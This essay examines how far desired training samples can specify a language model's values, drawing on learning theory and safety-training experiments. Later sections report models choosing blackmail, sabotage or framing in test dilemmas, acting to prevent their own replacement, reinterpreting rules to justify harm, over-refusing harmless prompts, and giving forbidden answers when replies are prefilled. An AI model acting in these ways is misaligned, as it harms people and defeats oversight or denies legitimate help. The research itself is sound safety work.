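Benchmarks where more is always better also can't show whether training overshoots. In one of Geng and colleagues' controlled tests, Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which three headings were preferred to two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. The pairs contained no example of too many headings. Such examples aren't needed for accuracy in mathematics, but a model can be too cautious, too frank or too deferential to the user, so a developer would need rejected examples of both too much and too little of each trait.

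Wrong-only training's advantage when a model gets many attempts is also useful only if a program can pick out the correct answer, which may appear once in 256 tries. A person who asks for advice on a family dispute gets one response, and no program can identify which of 256 is right.

AlpacaEval comes closer to measuring preferences, but it reports only how often, on average over prompts, a single AI judge picks the model's responses. This doesn't show whether the model would avoid a fluent response that the people who supplied the desired samples would reject. Testing that requires collecting such responses and having those people judge them, or at least counting the behaviour in question, as Razin and colleagues did with refusals.

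## Which values desired samples can specify

If a developer has unlimited desired samples and a model flexible enough to copy them exactly, how much the model learns about the developer's values depends on the kind of value. The examples in the table come from an assistant that answers medical questions.

| Kind of value | Example | What desired samples alone fix |
|---|---|---|
| Manner of answering | Plain words and a calm tone | The manner itself, on prompts like those in the data |
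| Ranking of acceptable answers | A thorough answer is better than an adequate one | How often each occurs, which may not match the ranking |
| Threshold of acceptability | How vague an answer can be before it is useless | No cut-off |
| Prohibition | Never disclose another patient's records | That some answers which obey it are acceptable |
| Relative badness of two wrongs | Disclosing records is worse than refusing a harmless question | Nothing |
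| Trade-off | How much detail to give up for readability | The balance in the cases shown |
| Rule with exceptions | Give dosages, except for a few dangerous drugs | The cases shown, but not whether there are further exceptions |

Desired samples most easily specify the style of an answer. If 70% of them open with a one-line summary, a model that copies them will open 70% of its answers that way, without needing to see a badly written answer. The samples can't specify thresholds because they don't reveal the class prior.

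### Frequency, merit and the acts nobody demonstrates

Rankings are harder to specify because, as with unequal propensities, how often an answer appears may not reflect how good it is. Suppose an adequate answer about persistent headaches takes two minutes to write and the best one takes twenty. Writers who spend equal time on each kind will produce ten adequate answers for every excellent one, and a model that copies them will give the excellent answer about 9% of the time.

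The samples don't provide even a misleading frequency for wrongs that nobody demonstrates. In the toy case, suppose that C discloses another patient's records and that a fourth response, F, refuses a harmless question. Neither appears in the desired samples. Here are two value systems a writer might have.

| | A | B | C (disclosure) | F (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 1 | 1 | −1 | −100 |
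| Second system | 1 | 1 | −100 | −1 |

A writer who can always produce A or B has no reason to write C or F under either system, so the desired samples are the same, and so is any model trained on them. The difference between the systems matters when the assistant is unsure what effect its answer will have. Suppose an answer has a 95% chance of being as good as A and a 5% chance of disclosing someone's records. Its expected value is 0.90 under the first system, which favours answering, and −4.05 under the second, which favours refusing.

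Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have studied this ambiguity for decades. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions different kinds of data cannot distinguish, even in infinite amounts. If an optimal demonstrator never visits a situation, the reward there can take any value that doesn't make going there attractive. In the toy case, C and F can have any values below 1.

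A demonstrator who makes mistakes can reveal more. Skalse and colleagues also consider a demonstrator who chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value. With the first system's values, this demonstrator would produce C about 0.135 times as often as A, and F almost never. With enough data, these rates would reveal how bad each response is. But a developer who collects only desired samples removes the mistakes and loses this information.

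Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining rewards lead to the same behaviour. An assistant that can always choose A or B never needs to know how C compares with F. However, they prove that a reward learned in one environment may be essentially unconstrained in another where the same actions have different consequences.

### What a detour reveals

We can learn more about trade-offs and prohibitions from demonstrations if we know what else the demonstrator could have done. Suppose a writer values an answer at its accuracy plus w times its readability. She writes an answer that scores 6 for accuracy and 7 for readability, although she could have written one that scores 9 and 5. Then 6 + 7w is at least 9 + 5w, so w is at least 1.5. On another prompt she chooses scores of 8 and 4 over 5 and 5, so w is at most 3. Together the two choices place w between 1.5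 and 3, but only because we assumed that she considered and rejected the other answers, which were not in the data.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, use the same idea to infer prohibitions for robots. They assume that the demonstrations are safe and that they know what quantity the demonstrator was trying to minimize. Any route that would make this quantity lower must break some constraint, or the demonstrator would have taken it. Their method samples such routes, treats them as unsafe, and solves for a forbidden region that fits both the safe and the unsafe routes. The method can be sure of finding only part of the forbidden region, because crossing the rest may not reduce the quantity.

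The method requires a known cost function because, according to *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022), many combinations of rewards and constraints can generate the same demonstrations. Under the condition given in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023), identifying a constraint completely requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and the constraint must be binding for each policy. A robot may be safe without complete identification if its tasks give it reason to enter only certain states.

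Desired samples give a language model evidence of a prohibition only where breaking it would have made an answer better in some other way. If a writer accepts a clumsy sentence to avoid naming a patient, that is some evidence of a privacy rule. Even a thousand answers about headaches provide no evidence of that rule if there was no reason to name anyone in them.

### Learning a rule from examples that obey it

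In 1967, Mark Gold asked when a learner can discover a rule only from examples that obey it. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes his model as a game. An opponent secretly picks a rule from a known list, then presents the examples it permits one at a time, in any order, so that each one eventually appears. After each example, the learner guesses the rule. The learner succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on.

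Suppose each rule sets which topics an assistant may discuss, and the topics are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each number n, the list has a rule that permits only topics 1 to n, and one more rule permits every topic. The opponent shows topic 1 repeatedly until the learner guesses "only topic 1", which it must eventually do because that may be the rule. The opponent then shows topic 2 until the learner guesses "topics 1 and 2", then topic 3, and so on. The examples eventually cover every topic, so the correct rule is "every topic", but the learner guesses a narrower rule infinitely often.

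Suppose a learner starts by guessing that every topic is permitted, but the true rule permits only topics 1 to 3. No permitted example will ever contradict the guess, although a single example of topic 4 marked as forbidden would. Gold proved that a learner given examples of both kinds, each labeled as permitted or forbidden, can identify any rule on a countable list (one whose items can be numbered). The learner only has to choose the first rule on the list that fits every label so far, because each wrong rule ahead of the true one eventually conflicts with some label.

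In 1980, Dana Angluin found the exact condition for learning a rule from permitted examples alone. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) state in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* that the condition requires every rule on the list to have a finite "tell-tale" set of permitted examples that no narrower rule on the list permits in full. The rule "every topic" has no such set here, because the narrower rule "only topics 1 to n" permits any finite set of topics once n is large enough.

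By this condition, a learner can tell from permitted examples which topic a rule excludes if it already knows that the rule excludes exactly one, but it can't tell whether the rule excludes any topic at all. Suppose the list contains, for each topic, the rule "everything except this topic". None of these rules is narrower than another, so a learner can identify the right one, for instance by always guessing that the exception is the lowest-numbered topic it hasn't seen. If the list also contains the rule "every topic, without exception", identification becomes impossible, because any finite set of examples leaves out some topic that might be the exception.

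Even when the learner knows there is one exception, a single mislabelled example can prevent it from finding that exception, because the sequence could then include every topic and be consistent with any exception. Li, Jiang and colleagues show that pairs are more robust here. In their model, each pair contains one permitted and one forbidden example, and the learner isn't told which is which. Every correct pair must include the exception, so two different correct pairs are enough to identify it, and a learner can still find it despite any finite number of wrong pairs. These unlabelled pairs fail for other lists, such as one that contains a rule and its exact opposite. DPO marks one response in each pair as preferred, but both responses may be acceptable, or neither.

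Gold's assumption of an opponent is extreme. When samples are random, if a response that the reference model often writes is missing from them, its absence is evidence against that response, as with C in the earlier calculation with 20 samples. A language model also starts with expectations about which rules people are likely to have. It may well learn the right prohibition from good examples, but when several rules fit those examples equally well, its expectations determine which one it learns.

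### Valid answers without knowing the rule

An assistant can obey a rule without identifying it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the learner's task from identifying the rule to producing new examples that the rule permits. They proved that a learner can do this for every countable list of rules, provided each rule permits infinitely many examples.

With the list that has at most one exception, for example, the assistant picks an unused topic numbered above t at step t. If topic 7 is forbidden, the assistant can't choose it from step 7 onwards, so it succeeds without learning whether an exception exists. The general algorithm, which *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarizes, keeps a chain of rules that fit the examples so far, each contained in the one before, and produces examples from a rule far along the chain. Eventually the chain includes the true rule and every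 later rule is contained in it, so all outputs from then on are permitted.

If the list of candidate rules is finite, a fixed number of examples is enough to start producing valid ones, whichever rule is true. But no fixed number is guaranteed to identify the rule, even when there are only two candidates. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's example, one rule permits every string and the other permits only strings of even length. An even-length string is valid under both rules, but no number of even-length examples can rule out the rule that permits every string.

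The medical equivalent is an assistant that doesn't know whether it may give dosages to everyone or only to clinicians. If it gives them only to clinicians, it obeys both rules, but if everyone is allowed them, it will turn away many people it ought to help.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that this trade-off is usually unavoidable. A generator has breadth, in their terms, if it can produce every permitted example it hasn't yet seen. For most lists of rules, a large class of generators, including those based on next-token prediction, cannot achieve breadth while producing only permitted examples. Suppose each rule on the list forbids at most one topic. A generator that covered exactly the permitted topics would leave out only the forbidden one, so its output would reveal the rule, which cannot be learned from permitted examples alone.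 If the learner also gets forbidden examples, it can achieve breadth and produce only permitted examples for any countable list.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, connect errors to missing negatives in a different way. They suppose that the training text contains only valid responses and that the model fits its distribution well. Let V be the set of valid responses and W the set of wrong ones. They then construct a test in which half the items come from the training distribution, p+, and half are random members of W. To use the model as a classifier, call a response valid if π gives it a probability above 1/|W|. Its error rate when generating satisfies

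error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|W| − m,

where m is the difference between π and p+ in the total probability of responses above the threshold.

The proof bounds twice the misclassification rate, which equals the share of wrong responses above the threshold plus the probability, under p+, of valid responses below it. Each wrong response above the threshold has probability greater than 1/|W| under π, so their share is at most their total probability under π. The second term is at most m plus π's total probability below the threshold. Valid responses contribute at most |V|/|W| to that total, and wrong responses make up the rest. Twice the misclassification rate is therefore at most π's probability of a wrong response plus |V|/|W| plus m.

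A birthday the model cannot know has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that gives all 365 dates equal probability puts every date below the threshold, so it misclassifies half of the test. The bound on its error rate is 0.9973, almost exactly the true rate of 364/365. More generally, Kalai and colleagues expect that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a base model will get at least 20% of all birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

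By the same argument, a model that fits its desired samples well will produce forbidden responses wherever it has not learned to distinguish them from permitted ones. A model can avoid the bound by always answering "I don't know", but then it no longer fits the samples and loses breadth.

### Experiments with models trained on good conduct

Removing bad examples from the training data doesn't reliably teach a model to avoid what they contained. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of web text, then gave them all the same instruction tuning, which included refusals. They measured how often each model complied with harmful requests after further fine-tuning on school mathematics.

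| Pretraining data | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals of harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, with texts explaining why the requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues think the model trained only on the safest text did worse because it had never encountered unsafe patterns and so hadn't learned how to respond to them.

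A model can also infer forbidden content from permitted content. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, built an artificial world in which drugs lead to outcomes. A model may say that a particular drug causes heart failure, since a patient might ask about side effects, but it may not name a drug when asked for something that causes heart failure. They removed every example of such forbidden answers from a small model's pretraining data. After safety training, the model refused direct requests, but it still gave forbidden answers to 30.6% of them when the researchers wrote the first word of its reply. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the figure was 43.2%.

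Removing every mention of a harmful outcome brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Inserting short verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe" throughout the text worked better, with figures of 7.6% and 2.2% and accuracy of 75.0%. These verdicts are in effect the kind of label that desired samples lack.

Developers can demonstrate a prohibition with desired samples that show the model refusing harmful requests, but training on these samples alone tends to make the model refuse too much. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering ordinary political questions. Training only on refusals raised the refusal rate on the target requests from 9.5% to 84.8%, but it also raised the rate from 2% to 74% on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that look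 dangerous.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports a milder case. Adding refusals of toxic prompts to ordinary fine-tuning data made two models resist more than 90% of harmful requests, but they also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic. This tendency appeared early in training.

Stock phrases in refusals seem to be one reason models refuse harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates each refusal into a statement that the model won't help and an explanation of why. Training on the explanation alone reduced false refusals and rarely made the model less safe. According to the paper, the stock phrases make the model more likely to rely on superficial features of a prompt.

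Desired samples can correct over-refusal if they include answers to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. López-Ávila and colleagues wrote pairs of similar prompts, one to refuse and one to answer, and included suitable training data for both. On held-out pairs, this cut refusals of the harmless prompts from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. They caution that the data sets compared were not perfectly matched.

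Training on helpful answers to harmless prompts can reduce unnecessary refusals without any rejected responses, because making a helpful answer more likely makes refusing that prompt less likely. The harmless prompts have to resemble the harmful ones, however. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models still refused far too often when the harmless examples came from Alpaca, a general instruction data set. Harmless prompts built from the innocent parts of harmful ones worked much better.

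In other experiments, including reasons in the desired samples had a larger effect than showing the desired behavior alone. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could pursue a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The model did so 22% of the time. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not act on a similar opportunity lowered the rate only to 15%. Fine-tuning on responses that also discussed the ethics of the situation lowered it to about 3%.

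A much smaller data set, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, reduced the rate to about 1%. The most important step in making this data set was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%. All of these runs used only desired samples, so good examples can teach restraint without any rejected responses. Examples that state reasons are more informative because several rules may fit the same act but not the same explanation.

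Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports more favourable results for plain demonstrations. Fine-tuning Gemini 3 Flash on chats that displayed chosen traits instilled those traits robustly, including in situations unlike those in training. A trait that shows in most replies is probably easier to demonstrate than a prohibition that rarely applies.

### The smallest additions that help

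Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data always identifies more than using either alone, unless one already identifies everything the other does. A developer supplementing desired samples should therefore choose data that identifies what those samples do not.

A few negatives near the boundary are enough to locate a prohibition or an exception. One forbidden string of odd length is enough to identify the rule about even-length strings. Suppose, more realistically, that requests range over 1,000 steps from harmless to dangerous, and that everything above some cut-off is forbidden. Ten judgements are enough to find the cut-off if each one concerns the request halfway between the most dangerous one known to be permitted and the least dangerous one known to be forbidden. Desired samples alone would show only that the cut-off is above the most dangerous request among them.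 Real prohibitions depend on more than one feature, so they need more examples. López-Ávila and colleagues started with about 40,000 harmful prompts to generate their pairs.

A developer who knows how often the reference model succeeds on each prompt has the missing class prior and, under SCAR, can apply a threshold. This success rate does not measure how bad the failures are, and it can vary widely between prompts. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) took harmless prompts that resemble attempts to get round a model's safeguards and sampled four responses to each from an 8-billion-parameter model, which refused 17.5% of the time on average. If that rate had applied to every prompt, about one prompt in a thousand would have drawn four refusals in a row. About 9% did, so the refusals must have been concentrated on certain prompts.

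Graded labels such as star ratings can show whether C is worse than F, though not by how much, provided that people also grade bad responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, noisy comparisons reveal the size of a difference, but they become uninformative when it is large. If A is worth 10 more than another response, reviewers will prefer the worse one about once in 22,000 comparisons. If the difference is 100, they will never do so in practice, and few data sets are large enough to distinguish these cases.

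Questions about risk work better. A developer could ask whether people would prefer a guaranteed refusal or an answer with a 1% chance of disclosing someone's records. A person with the second value system would accept that risk, but would prefer the refusal once the chance exceeded about 2%. A person with the first would accept any risk to avoid the refusal. Skalse and colleagues show that such choices determine the relative sizes of rewards, leaving open only the overall scale and changes that never affect a choice. The same questions can therefore determine how much of one good, such as detail, people would give up for another, such as readability.

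The last addition is to state the prohibition in words. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show how much a statement can change what a model learns from identical examples. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained the same set of cheese preferences. The first copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, which expressed only the cheese preferences. Afterward, the first preferred affordable art and transport, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions.

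They used the same approach on dilemmas in which a model can prevent its own replacement by doing harm. Documents explaining the intended values, followed by demonstrations, reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Demonstrations with written reasoning but no documents reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%. With far more demonstrations, however, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents.

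*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that prohibitions specify values better than positive preferences do, because anyone can check whether or not a prohibition has been broken. But a model that refuses everything breaks no prohibitions, so a list of them also needs examples or rules about when to help. Models can also misread rules that come without explanations. Li, Wichers and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B, after training on five such rules, reinterpreted its own policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed sub-rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the reasons for the rules reduced it to 2%.
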